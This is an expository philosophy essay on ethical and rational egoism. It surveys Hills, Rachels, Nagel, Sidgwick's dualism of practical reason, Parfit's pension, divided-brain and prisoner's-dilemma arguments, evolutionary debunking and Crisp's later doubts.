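In *The Beloved Self* (2010), the philosopher Alison Hills considers how egoists and their opponents should respond to their disagreement. The opponents, whom she calls moralists, believe that they have a reason to help people in need whether or not they gain by it. Hills thinks that they may use this belief as a premise against egoism, as long as they didn't reach it by assuming that egoism is false.

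People who disagree may be equally well placed to judge, and if they know this, it seems that each should suspend judgment. A moralist could answer that egoists are rare, and that those who rely on psychological egoism may not be equally well placed. But Hills points out that moralists also disagree about *why* they should help. Utilitarians think it is because helping increases happiness, and Kantians because nobody could will that everyone refuse to help. She considers their agreement superficial. Shaver disagrees, because a utilitarian can tell a Kantian that he is right that there is a reason to help but wrong about its source. Both also think that the death of the person in need would be bad, and that this is part of why they should help.

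Hills nevertheless concludes that egoists must suspend judgment but moralists needn't. She argues that rational egoism isn't a moral claim, so its supporters are seeking knowledge, and people who seek knowledge have to take disagreement seriously. Moralists mainly seek the ability to draw true moral conclusions for themselves, which she thinks people need if their acts are to have moral worth. Giving weight to other people's conclusions would not help moralists develop this ability.

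The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects with the example of a Moral Answers Machine. If using the machine were the only way to be sure of acting rightly, you ought to use it, even though you would not work out the answers yourself. Moralists therefore seem to care more about getting the right answer than about reaching it unaided, and disagreement is relevant to whether they have the right answer. If so, Hills has not shown that the two sides should respond differently to their disagreement. But an egoist gains little if both sides suspend judgment about whether the child's need is a reason to help, because egoism holds that it isn't one.

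### The blue-eyed and the self

The charge of arbitrariness starts from the principle that treating people differently requires a justification, which an egoist might accept. If someone thought he ought to maximise the welfare of blue-eyed people and ignore everyone else's, we would ask him what is special about blue eyes, and call his rule arbitrary if he had no answer. On this argument, an egoist must likewise say what is special about himself, because he favours a group with one member.

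James Rachels gave the best-known version of the argument that favouring oneself is arbitrary, which Leach restates in *The Best Criticism of Ethical Egoism*. Rachels asked what difference between the egoist and everybody else could justify her special treatment of herself. If there is none, she resembles a racist who favours a group simply because he belongs to it. The egoist might answer that she knows her own wants better than other people's, or that what happens to her affects her more immediately. Leach doesn't see why either fact should matter morally. Knowing someone's wants helps you benefit that person, but it doesn't show that nobody else's wants count.

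An egoist can also reply that she doesn't consider herself special, because she thinks everyone should favour themselves. This makes her rule general, but a general rule can still be arbitrary. A racist who thought every race should favour its own members would still have to explain why race matters.

An egoist might reply that it isn't arbitrary for people to favour themselves if they prefer their own welfare to other people's, just as it isn't arbitrary for someone who likes anchovies and hates broccoli to buy anchovies. But a preference for blue-eyed people doesn't justify ignoring everyone else, so the egoist has to show that her preference is more like the one for anchovies. The reply also fails for anyone who lacks the preference. Egoism implies that a mother who cares more about her son's future than her own ought to put herself first, but the reply gives her no justification for doing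 so. Appealing to preferences better supports the view that people should do whatever best satisfies their preferences, and those may include helping others.

A more promising reply is that some distinctions need no further justification. We ask why eye colour matters when someone says she helps people because they are blue-eyed, but we don't ask why being better off matters when she says that is why she went to the dentist. Sidgwick similarly held that the distinction between one individual and another is fundamental.

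This reply shows that a person's own welfare gives her reasons. But if a nurse says she gave a stranger morphine to stop his pain, we don't ask why that matters either. The fault in the blue-eyed rule was that it gave no weight to the welfare of anyone but blue-eyed people. Similarly, the egoist needs to justify her complete lack of basic concern for others, and "It will make me better off" explains only her concern for herself.

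The argument that favouring oneself is arbitrary may also condemn people who favour their families. If a difference in treatment always needs a justification, then "she is my daughter" may seem no better than "she is me". Some utilitarians would accept this, and add that parents should usually look after their own children because children do better that way. Ross and Prichard could not accept it, because both thought that a person's duties depend on relations such as child to parent and friend to friend. Ross complained that ideal utilitarianism makes the distinction between oneself and others morally insignificant, and noted that some people would consider this enough to refute the theory.

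The safer way to distinguish a parent's partiality from an egoist's is by degree. A mother who saves her own child first can still think that another child's life matters and that she should save that child too if she can, whereas an egoist gives the other child's life no weight of its own. The charge of arbitrariness works best against giving others no weight, which people who give their families some priority needn't do. One could also say that parenthood is a relevant relation because a parent has brought a child into the world and taken on its care, while being oneself involves nothing of the kind. An egoist will find this unconvincing, because being the person who will feel the pain looks at least as important as being that person's mother.

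### Nagel on pain

Thomas Nagel's argument about pain, from *The View from Nowhere* (1986), tries to show that the reasons an egoist already accepts extend to other people. It runs roughly as follows:

1. My pain gives me a reason to stop it.
2. I have this reason because of how the pain feels, and not because the pain is mine.
3. Other people's pain feels bad in the same way.
4. So I also have a reason to stop other people's pain.

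The egoist will deny step 2. She can say that Anna's toothache is bad *for Anna* and gives a reason only to Anna. The same reply defeats Moore's argument about "my own good". But if she is right, your agony is, by itself, no reason for me not to torture you. Stuart Rachels draws this out in *Nagelian arguments against egoism* (2002), and calls ethical egoism "a wicked doctrine that is wickedly hard to refute".

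Rachels examines several arguments, drawn from Nagel's work, that a reason to end one person's pain is a reason for everyone to end it. According to one, my pain seems bad when I reflect on it, even if I don't reflect on its relation to me. According to another, it would seem bad even if I were unable to think about that relation. Rachels thinks both fail. An egoist can point out that food may taste good to someone because she is hungry, whether or not she is thinking about her hunger. Similarly, I could have a reason to end a pain because it is mine, even if I never think about whose pain it is.

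The argument he thinks has some force appeals to introspection. When I attend to a pain, I seem to find a reason to end it that has nothing to do with its being mine. This is only modest evidence, because people can examine only their own pains in this way and so can't compare them with anyone else's. But it does mean the egoist has to claim that the reason depends on something that doesn't seem to be part of it.

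Other critics question whether pain is always bad. Hookom's student thesis, *But What Kind of Badness?*, argues that grief is a counterexample and that Nagel relies on an implausible account of what pain is like. A widow might well not want to be rid of her grief. Such cases would limit Nagel's argument but not save egoism, because the argument requires only that some pains, such as toothache, are bad because of how they feel.

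The conclusion may also seem too strong. In *Hedonic value* (1998), Stuart Rachels argues that we have as much reason to promote other people's pleasure and relieve their suffering as our own. A father would then have as much reason to relieve a stranger's toothache as his daughter's, which brings back the worry about families. However, someone can accept step 4 and add that a father has further reasons to help his daughter because she is his. Egoism is false if the stranger's pain gives him any reason to act that doesn't depend on his own benefit.

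Prichard argued in 1912 that if the badness of pain were the reason we ought not to hurt other people, it would equally be a reason not to hurt ourselves. But we call people who hurt themselves for nothing foolish, not wrong. He concluded that pain's badness isn't what makes cruelty wrong. But pain could still give us a reason in both cases, and the relation between the person acting and her victim could explain why only cruelty to others is wrong. An ethical egoist can't use Prichard's observation, because on her theory hurting yourself for nothing is clearly wrong, while hurting someone else is wrong only if it is bad for you.

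## Sidgwick's conflict between self-interest and impartial reason

Prichard and Ewing thought that egoists had overlooked reasons that everyone else could see. Sidgwick, a utilitarian, saw those reasons too, and thought that anyone who reflected carefully would recognise that other people's happiness matters as much as her own. But he found that careful reflection also supports rational egoism, and that reason gives us no way to choose between the two when they conflict. He called this the dualism of practical reason, where practical reason is our ability to work out what we ought to do.

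### Two convictions and a dose of medicine

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* (2004) quotes an 1889 passage in which Sidgwick described two of his convictions. One was that he ought to sacrifice his own happiness whenever this would add more to other people's happiness than it took from his. The other was that it would be irrational to sacrifice any of his happiness unless he would at some time get an equivalent amount back. Both seemed to him equally clear and certain, and he thought that most people shared them.

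Skelton (2025), in *Sidgwick's Ethics*, illustrates the conflict with Bloggs, who has promised some medicine to Jones. Bloggs then catches a mild form of Jones's illness. Without the medicine, Bloggs will have a few months of mild pain, and Jones a few months of much worse pain. Jones cannot harm Bloggs for breaking the promise. Utilitarianism requires Bloggs to hand over the medicine, but egoism requires him to keep it.

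Sidgwick traced utilitarianism and egoism each back to an abstract principle he considered self-evident. The principle of benevolence holds that one person's good is no more important than another's from the point of view of the universe, and that a rational being ought to aim at good in general. The principle of prudence holds that a person ought to aim at her own good over her whole life, giving equal weight to equal amounts of good whenever they come. Sidgwick also argued that happiness is the only ultimate good and that ordinary moral rules, such as the rule against lying, depend on more basic principles. Combined with these claims, benevolence leads to something close to utilitarianism and prudence to something close to egoism.

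The step from prudence to egoism is doubtful. Someone who feasts tonight without caring that it will bring on her gout seems irrational, so people plausibly ought to care about their own future good. Egoism adds that they ought to care about nothing else for its own sake. Skelton argues that the authorities Sidgwick cited support prudence but not this addition. Butler, for example, thought we have a duty to pursue our own happiness, but only within limits set by our other duties. In Skelton's view, Sidgwick should have concluded that both principles had support and that he could find no strict order of priority between them.

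### Sympathy, God and psychical research

The conflict would do no practical harm if promoting everyone's happiness always promoted one's own. Sidgwick thought that sympathy brings the two closer than most people realise. A sympathetic Bloggs might be happier going without the medicine than thinking about Jones's suffering. Sidgwick considered ordinary selfishness one of the most flagrant kinds of imprudence.

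But sympathy is not enough to reconcile duty with self-interest when duty requires someone to risk his life. He may love one or two people so much that his life would be worthless to him if he saved it by sacrificing their happiness. Sidgwick doubted that many people, "sitting down in a cool hour", would say this of themselves, and duty may require them to risk their lives for strangers. He added in *The Methods of Ethics* that utilitarianism is less likely than common-sense morality to coincide with self-interest, because it demands greater sacrifices.

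God could remove the conflict by rewarding people who promote the general happiness and punishing those who don't, if necessary after death. A rational egoist who believed this would need no other reason to live as a utilitarian. Sidgwick was drawn to the idea but could find no self-evident intuition that it was true. He wondered whether he might assume it anyway, since people accept some unproven beliefs about nature because their other beliefs would not hold together without them. He also looked for evidence, and in 1882 he helped found the Society for Psychical Research, partly in the hope of showing that people survive death. By the end of his life he thought this work had largely been a waste of time.

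Sidgwick ended the first edition of his book by calling the search for a perfect ideal of rational conduct "foredoomed to inevitable failure". Later editions were less bleak in tone but reached the same conclusion.

Broad objected that the two principles would be inconsistent even if God rewarded the virtuous. Bloggs should then hand over the medicine on either theory, but an egoist would say that he should do it for the reward, and a utilitarian that he should do it for Jones. Divine reward may still have been enough for Sidgwick, who wanted above all to know which acts are rational.

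Derek Parfit thought Sidgwick's despair was overstated. He suggested that when one act would be better for everyone and another would be better for ourselves or people close to us, we often have sufficient reason to do either. On this view, Bloggs would act rationally whether he kept the medicine or gave it away. This removes the contradiction but gives up egoism, which implies that giving the medicine away would be irrational.

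### The distinction between one person and another

Sidgwick gives his best-known defence of egoism in the final chapter of *The Methods of Ethics*. He begins by claiming that "the distinction between any one individual and any other is real and fundamental". He infers that each of us is concerned with the quality of her own existence in an important sense in which she is not concerned with anyone else's. He doesn't see how anyone could prove that this distinction should not determine a person's ultimate end.

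In the passage, Sidgwick explains how an egoist can resist a utilitarian who tells her that other people's happiness is as much a part of universal good as her own. As in the reply to Moore, she claims only that her happiness is the ultimate end *for her*. Philosophers disagree about whether he also meant to give a positive argument for egoism.

Sidgwick is most naturally read as pointing out that each person has her own history and memories, and perhaps a special awareness of what goes on in her mind. Shaver replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that utilitarians accept all these facts without becoming egoists. To connect the facts with egoism, the philosopher David Phillips adds the premise that if individuals are really distinct, each ought to have a special concern for her own existence. Skelton objects that this derives an "ought" from an "is", which Sidgwick himself thought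 illegitimate. And a special concern for oneself need not be one's only concern. Phillips accepts this second point in *Symposium on David Phillips's Sidgwickian Ethics*. He thinks the argument supports agent-relative reasons, such as a reason for Bloggs to relieve his own pain because it is his, but not egoism.

David Brink reads the passage as an argument about compensation. On his reading, because people are separate, Jones's relief can't compensate Bloggs for his pain, so it is unreasonable to demand that Bloggs suffer for Jones. Jones's relief indeed doesn't compensate Bloggs, but the conclusion follows only if a sacrifice is irrational whenever the person who makes it gets nothing back. That was one of the two convictions Sidgwick started with, and the separateness of persons doesn't establish it.

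Perhaps Sidgwick was only defending egoism against philosophers who deny that people are separate. Arthur Schopenhauer held that a single will underlies everything, and that a virtuous person recognises that his self is identical with everyone else's. If that were true, nobody would have interests of her own for egoism to favour. Skelton thinks this reading of the passage is more plausible. The passage would then defend the egoist's assumption that people are separate, but it would give nobody a reason to become an egoist.

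Sidgwick may also have meant that an individual's point of view and the point of view of the universe are both natural, while anything in between, such as a family's or a country's, is arbitrary. But people also belong to families and countries, so it is hard to see why only the two extremes should count. Sidgwick condemned "national egoism", the view that a state should consider only its own interests, as immoral. Skelton points out that a nationalist could reuse the passage with "nation" in place of "individual". An egoist might answer that a nation has no experiences apart from those of its citizens, whereas each person has her own. That is a good reason to care about persons more than nations, but it applies to other people as much as to oneself.

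None of these readings gives a sound argument that a person's own good is her only reason to act. The passage does support Sidgwick's more modest claim that nobody has proved the egoist wrong, so later philosophers looked for considerations that would make egoism the less reasonable view.

### The pension

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued that egoism is an unstable compromise between utilitarianism and the present-aim theory, which bases reasons for acting only on a person's current aims.

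| Theory | Does it matter who gets the good? | Does it matter when? |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | No | No |
| Rational egoism | Yes | No |
| Present-aim theory | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a woman of thirty knows that she will want a good pension when she is seventy, but doesn't want one now. All her present desires concern herself, but they are for other things. Paying into a pension now would be best for her over her whole life, so egoism requires her to do it. The present-aim theory doesn't, because none of her current aims gives her a reason to pay.

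Someone who cares only about her present desires might ask the egoist why she should give up something she wants now for a later good she doesn't want. The obvious answer is that only the amount of good matters, not when it comes. But then it shouldn't matter who gets it either, and the egoist has argued for utilitarianism. If the egoist says instead that a person's reasons depend on who she is, the questioner can ask why they don't also depend on what time it is.

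Sidgwick asked why an egoist should care more about her own future feelings than about other people's. He didn't pursue the question because he thought that, according to common sense, people don't need to be given reasons for seeking their own interest.

A better answer for the egoist is that the woman will get her money back. She gives something up at thirty and benefits at seventy, whereas Bloggs gets nothing in return if he gives his medicine to Jones. This is a real difference, but a present-aim theorist can agree that the same woman will benefit and deny that this gives her a reason to make the sacrifice at thirty. The answer also assumes that being the same person at thirty and at seventy is what matters, which Parfit disputed on other grounds.

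Most people will think the woman foolish to ignore her old age. Parfit's "critical" version of the present-aim theory can accommodate this, because it counts only aims that are not irrational, and a defender can add that it is irrational not to care about one's own future. But anyone who accepts that some patterns of concern are irrational could also say that it is irrational not to care whether a child drowns, so an egoist would gain little from this reply.

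Parfit's comparison shifts some of the burden of proof to egoists, though it doesn't refute egoism. Egoists often treat self-interest as the minimum that reason requires, so that only morality needs a special justification. But the present-aim theory demands less than egoism, since it doesn't require the woman to give up anything she wants now for the sake of her old age.

### Divided brains

Parfit also questioned whether it matters so much that a future person will be *me*. Suppose surgeons transplant half of Anna's brain into a new body and destroy her old one. The woman who wakes up has Anna's memories, character and goals. It seems reasonable to say that she is Anna, and for Anna to care about her beforehand in the special way people care about their own futures.

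Now suppose the surgeons put each half of Anna's brain into a different body, and two women wake up, Beth and Cara. Both have Anna's memories, character and goals. Parfit's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anna has reason to care specially about both Beth and Cara, since each is related to her just as the single survivor was.
2. Beth and Cara go on to live different lives, so they are two people.
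3. So they can't both be Anna.
4. So what gives Anna reason for special concern is her psychological connection to them, through memories and the like, and not identity.
5. Such connections may be missing between a person now and the same person many years later.
6. So a person need not care specially about all of her future, and she may have reason to care specially about other people who are connected to her in this way.

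Before the operation, Anna would be unlikely to arrange for one of the two women not to wake up, which supports the first step. If the argument works, the woman of thirty may have little reason to care about her pension. Parfit used the example of a young smoker to suggest that a person might rationally give less weight to his older self's suffering.

An egoist can reply that special concern depends on psychological *continuity*, an overlapping chain of connections. At seventy, the woman may remember nothing from when she was ten. But she remembers being forty, and at forty she remembered being ten, so she is continuous with the child. Beth and Cara are both continuous with Anna, so this view explains the operation as well as Parfit's account does. It also gives people a reason to care about their whole futures that does not extend to strangers. But Anna's "self-interest" would then cover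 two people whose interests might conflict.

Parfit could respond that continuity isn't always enough to justify special concern. Some young people worry about turning into someone they would dislike, and see no reason to care specially about that person. Others care about their distant future selves, however much they expect to change. Shaver concludes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that these conflicting intuitions can't settle what special concern depends on. He adds that if such concern requires both continuity and direct connections, an egoist may care less about some of her future selves, but she gains no reason to care about people who are connected to her without being continuous with her. The argument would then push egoists towards the present-aim theory more than towards concern for others.

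### Evolution as a tie-breaker

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer are utilitarians who share Sidgwick's view that ethics rests on self-evident principles. In a 2012 paper and their book *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), they argue that the theory of evolution explains away the appeal of egoism but not that of utilitarianism. Their argument has four steps:

1. Believing in rational egoism helps people to survive and reproduce, whether or not it is true.
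2. So people would probably find egoism convincing even if it were false, and the fact that they find it convincing does not support it.
3. Believing in utilitarianism doesn't help people to survive and reproduce.
4. So the fact that utilitarianism seems true on reflection can still support it.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that things other than evolution can also produce unreliable beliefs. Hooker (2016), in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, suggests that utilitarian ideas might have spread because people associated them with a perfectly impartial and benevolent god. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think people could reach the principle of benevolence by reasoning. The ability to reason evolved because it was useful, but it also lets people discover truths that don't help them survive, such as those of advanced mathematics.

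The usual objection is to step 1, because evolution favours people who help their relatives over people who help only themselves. Hooker imagines Jack, who is too old to have more children and can help his elderly mother, his 33-year-old daughter, or himself. Egoism implies that he should help himself. But his daughter is most likely to pass on his genes, so evolution should favour the belief that he ought to help her. Egoistic beliefs might spread at the expense of utilitarian ones, but they should lose out to the belief that people ought to make sacrifices for their descendants.

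De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that the two beliefs recommend much the same behaviour. To pass on her genes, a person normally needs to live a long time, find a mate and acquire resources and status, all of which an egoist would want anyway. Most parents' lives also go better when their children do well. So egoism is much closer than utilitarianism to concern for kin.

Shaver doubts that closeness is enough. It is hard to think of a plausible argument from duties to relatives to egoism, so discrediting those duties would not discredit egoism. He also points out that if believing in egoism helped people reproduce, we would expect many people to believe in it, and very few do. This second point gives egoists only limited help, because Sidgwick counted agreement among competent judges as one test of a self-evident principle, and a view that so few people hold would have difficulty meeting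 it.

Utilitarians face another difficulty because they need the belief that pain is bad, and this belief also seems likely to help people survive, whether or not it is true. De Lazari-Radek and Singer answer that people avoid pain anyway, so they didn't need to evolve a belief that it is bad. But people also look after themselves without believing that self-interest is their only reason to act, so if this answer defends the belief about pain, it also defends egoism.

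The evolutionary argument may also undermine some other arguments against egoism. Nagel's argument about pain starts from the premise that I have a reason to stop my own pain. If evolution makes us doubt that our own welfare gives us reasons, we can't rely on that premise. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can avoid this problem by treating benevolence as self-evident rather than deriving it from self-interest.

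### Crisp's change of mind

The Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp defended something like Sidgwick's dualism in a 2006 book. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (2025), which shares its title with de Lazari-Radek and Singer's paper, he explains why he now thinks egoism is less secure than utilitarianism.

Crisp still defends egoism against several of de Lazari-Radek and Singer's arguments. He agrees with Hooker that evolution favours partial concern for oneself and one's relatives, and so selects for neither pure egoism nor pure impartiality. A critic might say that any bias towards oneself is suspect because it aids survival. Crisp replies on the egoist's behalf that mathematical ability also aids survival, which does not make us doubt that 7 + 5 = 12. De Lazari-Radek and Singer also claim that thinkers in Judaism, Christianity, Confucianism and other traditions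 converged on universal benevolence. Crisp answers that these traditions mostly teach about particular roles and reciprocity, which is far from utilitarianism, and that an egoist could cite them in support of reasonable self-love.

He also finds the argument from personal identity against egoism less convincing than Parfit does. Even if David Hume was right that a person is only a connected series of experiences, with no soul, an egoist can still say that each of us ought to make her own series go as well as possible, giving equal weight to every part of it.

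Crisp's doubts come from comparing two choices. In the first, both options involve the same injustice, but one produces more happiness. He thinks no reasonable person could deny there is a reason to choose the happier option, even if other considerations would often outweigh it. In the second, the options differ only in whether he does better and an innocent stranger worse, or the reverse. Here he feels much less sure that he has a reason to favour himself, since that reason would rest only on the fact that one of the people is him, not on one option having more value.

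To bring out the difference, Crisp imagines two planets. The inhabitants of one are willing to sacrifice value for no reason, while those of the other are entirely unselfish and give no weight to whether a benefit goes to themselves. Crisp doubts the rationality of the first group more. This is reasonable, but an egoist will agree that they are irrational only if they throw away their own happiness. If they throw away only other people's, she will deny that they had any reason to preserve it. The example therefore weakens egoism mainly for people who already accept that things can have value from no particular person's point of view.

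Crisp also takes the Buddhist view that no self lasts through time more seriously than he used to. If there are only moments of consciousness, it is hard to say what could be good *for* someone, except perhaps for a subject that exists for a moment. A utilitarian can still say that a world with more well-being is better. But Crisp acknowledges that this would no longer be a theory of what anyone has reason to do, because it would be about events and their value instead of actions and reasons. He welcomes this, since he has come to believe that free will is an incoherent idea. But for someone like Bloggs who wants to know what to do, utilitarianism would lose much of its point, as egoism would.

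Although these arguments favour utilitarianism, Crisp suspends judgment, because many philosophers who are as well placed as he is disagree with him and he has no good reason to think his judgment is better than theirs. Hills thought that disagreement should trouble egoists but not their opponents, but Crisp applies this reasoning to everyone. Sidgwick similarly wrote that when he had no more reason to suspect an error in another mind than in his own, comparing the two judgments reduced him temporarily to "a state of neutrality". Crisp thinks people can't stop their own views from seeming true to them, but can stop assuming that things are as they seem. He suggests that philosophers suspend the debate between egoism, utilitarianism and their rivals, and study where moral beliefs come from and why people disagree about them.

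## When each person's pursuit of self-interest leaves everyone worse off

Even without deciding whether egoism is true, philosophers can ask what happens when people follow it. An egoist has no reason to mind if following it only makes other people suffer. But sometimes every member of a group does what is best for her and each ends up worse off than if none had, which is bad by the egoist's own standard.

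### Two prisoners

*Embracing self-defeat in normative theory* (Fullhart, 2023) gives a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the police are holding Andy and Betty for robbing a bank. If both confess, each serves seven years. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten years.

The structure is easier to see if we count how many of the next ten years each of them spends free:

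| | Betty stays silent | Betty confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Andy stays silent | Andy 9, Betty 9 | Andy 0, Betty 10 |
| Andy confesses | Andy 10, Betty 0 | Andy 3, Betty 3 |

As in Moseley's version, confessing is better for each of them whatever the other does. It gives Andy ten years of freedom instead of nine if Betty stays silent, and three instead of none if she confesses. So two egoists will both confess and get three years of freedom each, when they could have had nine by staying silent. This is the only equilibrium, since from any other outcome at least one of them could gain by switching. Promising to stay silent would not help, because each would gain by breaking the promise.

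The example assumes that Andy and Betty care only about time in prison, and that neither will feel guilty or take revenge. If they expected to meet again, Betty might refuse to cooperate with Andy later because he confessed, so confessing might no longer be best for him. For this reason, Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, thought that true dilemmas between two people are rare outside prisons and game theory.

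### How much concern is enough

Suppose that Andy cares about Betty and values each year of her freedom at a fraction *a* of a year of his own. If she stays silent, his silence is worth 9 + 9*a* to him and his confession is worth 10, so he prefers silence when *a* is more than 1/9. If she confesses, his silence is worth 10*a* and his confession 3 + 3*a*, so he prefers silence only when *a* is more than 3/7.

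The two thresholds differ because staying silent adds more to his sentence when Betty confesses. If she is silent, his silence adds one year to his sentence and takes nine off hers. If she confesses, it adds three years to his and takes seven off hers.

| Weight each gives to the other's freedom | What happens |
|---|---|
| Less than 1/9 | Each confesses, whatever the other does |
| Between 1/9 and 3/7 | Each does whatever the other does, so both staying silent and both confessing are equilibria |
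| More than 3/7 | Each stays silent, whatever the other does |

The dilemma disappears if each prisoner values the other's freedom a little under half as much as their own, so they don't have to care about each other equally. A lower level of concern, such as a quarter, is enough only if each trusts the other to stay silent.

But an egoist can't conclude that caring about Betty would be good for Andy. If he cares and she doesn't, he serves ten years and she goes free. Both are better off when both care than when neither does, but each benefits from the *other's* concern.

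Parfit distinguishes two ways in which concern for Betty could lead Andy to stay silent. His concern might change what is good for him, for instance by making him miserable if she were in prison, so that silence might be best for him and an egoist could recommend it. Or silence might still be worse for him, and he might choose it anyway for her sake. Egoism implies that this second choice is wrong, even if both prisoners make it and both gain.

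### Commuters and fishermen

Dilemmas involving many people are much more common. In one of Parfit's examples, each commuter gets to work faster by driving, but if everyone drives, everyone is slower than if they had all taken the bus. In another, each fisherman does better by catching more from an overfished sea, but if they all do, each catches less. In such large groups, one person's choice hardly affects what most of the others do, so the prospect of future cooperation gives an egoist much less reason to hold back.

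Suppose that a commuter who drives saves ten minutes and delays each of 3,000 other people by one second. If all 3,001 drive, each of them saves ten minutes and loses fifty. Each driver delays the others by fifty minutes in total, so someone who gives their time more than a fifth of the weight she gives her own will take the bus. People may drive anyway because a one-second delay seems not to matter to anybody. Parfit considered this reasoning a serious mistake and suggested that people ask whether an act is one of a set of acts that together harm others.

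A group of egoists might solve the problem by changing the rules. A toll high enough to make the bus better for each of them would work, and each has reason to vote for one. But campaigning for a toll takes time, and everyone would benefit whether or not they helped, so each egoist may leave the campaigning to someone else.

### Parfit's kinds of self-defeat

Parfit called a theory self-defeating when following it, or trying to, makes people do worse by the theory's own standard. The self-defeat is direct if it comes from successfully doing what the theory requires, and indirect if it comes from trying to follow the theory or from the motives that go with it. Either kind can occur when one person follows the theory alone, or only when a group does. Parfit was writing about rational egoism, which he called the self-interest theory, but ethical egoism recommends the same acts.

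| Kind of self-defeat | What happens | Does it affect egoism? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct and individual | One person successfully follows the theory and does worse by its standard | Never |
| Indirect and individual | One person does worse by its standard because of her efforts to follow it or her motives | Often |
| Direct and collective | Everyone in a group successfully follows it, and each does worse by its standard than if nobody had | Often |

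The first kind is impossible for egoism. If a woman's choices gave her the best life open to her, each choice was the best she could have made for herself, so she followed egoism throughout.

Pursuing self-interest can also leave the person who pursues it worse off. People who aim too hard at their own happiness may miss it. In an example from Parfit, a man's car breaks down at midnight in a desert, and the only other driver would take him home for a large reward, payable on arrival. The man never does what he believes will be worse for him, so he knows that he wouldn't pay once he was home. He can't lie convincingly, so the other driver can tell, and leaves him there for the night. He would have got home if he had been the sort of person who keeps promises even when doing so is worse for him.

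Parfit did not think this refutes egoism, because egoism doesn't require the man to stay as he is. Being trustworthy would be better for him, so he ought to become trustworthy if he can. If a patient ignores his doctor's advice to move to a healthier climate and then dies, his death doesn't show that the advice was bad. Crisp (2013) goes further in *Are egoism and consequentialism self-refuting?*, arguing that egoism, properly stated, isn't even indirectly self-defeating.

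Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, finds Parfit's reply too generous to rational egoism. On Parfit's account, rational egoism also implies that the most rational disposition is never to act against one's own interest. Someone who has this disposition and can't get rid of it is as rational as she can be, and does worse because of it. Adams thinks this counts strongly against a theory of rationality, if doing worse by the theory's own standard matters at all.

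Rational egoism also implies that people sometimes can't avoid acting irrationally. The man in the desert acted irrationally if he could have become trustworthy but didn't, and if he did become trustworthy, he acts irrationally when he pays the reward. Parfit accepted this implication but denied that it was a good objection to the theory. Mintoff (1996), in *Is the Self-Interest Theory Self-Defeating?*, argues that none of Parfit's replies is adequate.

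An egoist can say that these verdicts concern different choices, first what sort of person to become and later whether to pay, and that the man should regard the reward as the price of getting home. The verdicts therefore don't contradict each other, but the result is still awkward. It is more awkward for ethical egoism, which implies that the man has a duty to become someone who keeps his promises and then acts wrongly by keeping this one.

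### Whether the prisoners refute egoism

Egoism's direct collective self-defeat is harder to dismiss, because Andy and Betty make no mistakes and can follow egoism successfully without changing their motives. Two other prisoners who faced the same possible sentences and both stayed silent might tell them, "You think we are irrational, but we got nine years of freedom and you got three."

Parfit considered how an egoist could answer. Together, the silent prisoners did better than Andy and Betty, but each would have done even better by confessing. They were better off only because each was lucky enough to have a partner who didn't confess. Rational egoism applies to everyone, but as a theory of each individual's reasons, it doesn't imply that everyone will do well if everyone follows it. Adams compares the egoist to an investment adviser, who doesn't promise that her advice will work out better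 for a client if other people follow it too.

Fullhart defends self-defeating theories more generally. One objection is that they are inconsistent, because they imply that each prisoner ought to confess and also that the two of them ought to stay silent. Fullhart replies that these judgments compare different options. The first compares Andy's two choices, whatever Betty does. The second compares both staying silent with both confessing, and neither prisoner can choose between those outcomes alone.

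Another objection is that such a theory gives Andy no usable guidance, since he can't act on both judgments. Fullhart imagines two advisers with the same values, one of whom ignores some of the available information. Andy should listen to the one who considers all of it. He knows that Betty will either confess or stay silent and that his choice won't affect hers. The advice to stay silent for his own benefit ignores this by treating him as if he could choose for both of them.

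This seems right about rational egoism. If Andy's only aim is his own freedom, it is hard to see what reason he could have to stay silent. The argument is less helpful to ethical egoism, which is supposed to be a morality. Parfit thought that, on most views, morality is "essentially a collective code" that answers the question of how we should all act. If egoists had to choose a code for schools to teach, each would do best to vote for some version of ordinary morality. Ethical egoism would then imply that its own defenders should want people not to learn it.

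An egoist can deny that morality is a collective code in Parfit's sense. Adams gives her some support, though not to defend egoism. Parfit asked what would happen if everyone followed a moral theory perfectly, which Adams considers "an implausibly romantic constraint" because nobody expects that of any theory. But Adams accepts a weaker requirement, that affirming a moral principle partly means believing that people should in general teach it. Ethical egoism will probably fail this test too, since most people are better off with neighbours who have learned to keep promises even when it is against their own interest.

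Fullhart points out that even if ethical egoism fails as a morality for this reason, that wouldn't settle what Andy ought to do all things considered. Morality might require him to stay silent even though he had most reason to confess. Collective self-defeat therefore gives egoists another reason to retreat from ethical to rational egoism, as Shaver advised.

### Parents who put their own children first

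An ethical egoist might retort that ordinary morality has the same fault. Most people think that parents should give priority to their own children. Parfit imagined two parents, strangers to each other, who can't communicate. Each has four children in mortal danger. Each parent can save either one of her own children or three of the other's. The table shows how many of the first parent's children survive, assuming that the two parents never rescue the same child:

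| | The other parent saves one of her own | The other parent saves three of the first parent's |
|---|---|---|
| The first parent saves one of her own | 1 | 4 |
| The first parent saves three of the other's | 0 | 3 |

Whatever the other parent does, each parent has one more surviving child if she saves her own child. But if both parents do this, only two of the eight children survive, one from each family. If both had saved the other's children, six would have survived, three from each family. The choice has the same structure as the prisoners', although neither parent is thinking of herself. The problem comes from giving priority to particular people, whether oneself or one's children.

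Duties not to harm people can have the same result. Hammerton (2020), in *Agent-relative consequentialism and collective self-defeat*, discusses a case in which Charlie and Debbie each have a powerful desire to kill and will each kill three children unless treated. Each has a drug that would prevent one killing if they took it themselves, or two if they gave it to the other. If each cares above all about not killing, each will take their own drug and kill two children. If they had exchanged drugs, each would have killed only one.

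Parfit concluded that ordinary morality needs revising. In such cases, he argued, people should ideally do whatever would best achieve the aims of each of them, so the parents should save each other's children. He also considered cases where some people won't cooperate. If fishermen are overfishing to feed their children, there is some smallest number who could hold back and leave each of their own families better fed than if nobody had. Parfit thought a fisherman ought to hold back if he expects at least that many to do so. This would make people conditional cooperators, like prisoners whose concern for each other lies between the two thresholds.

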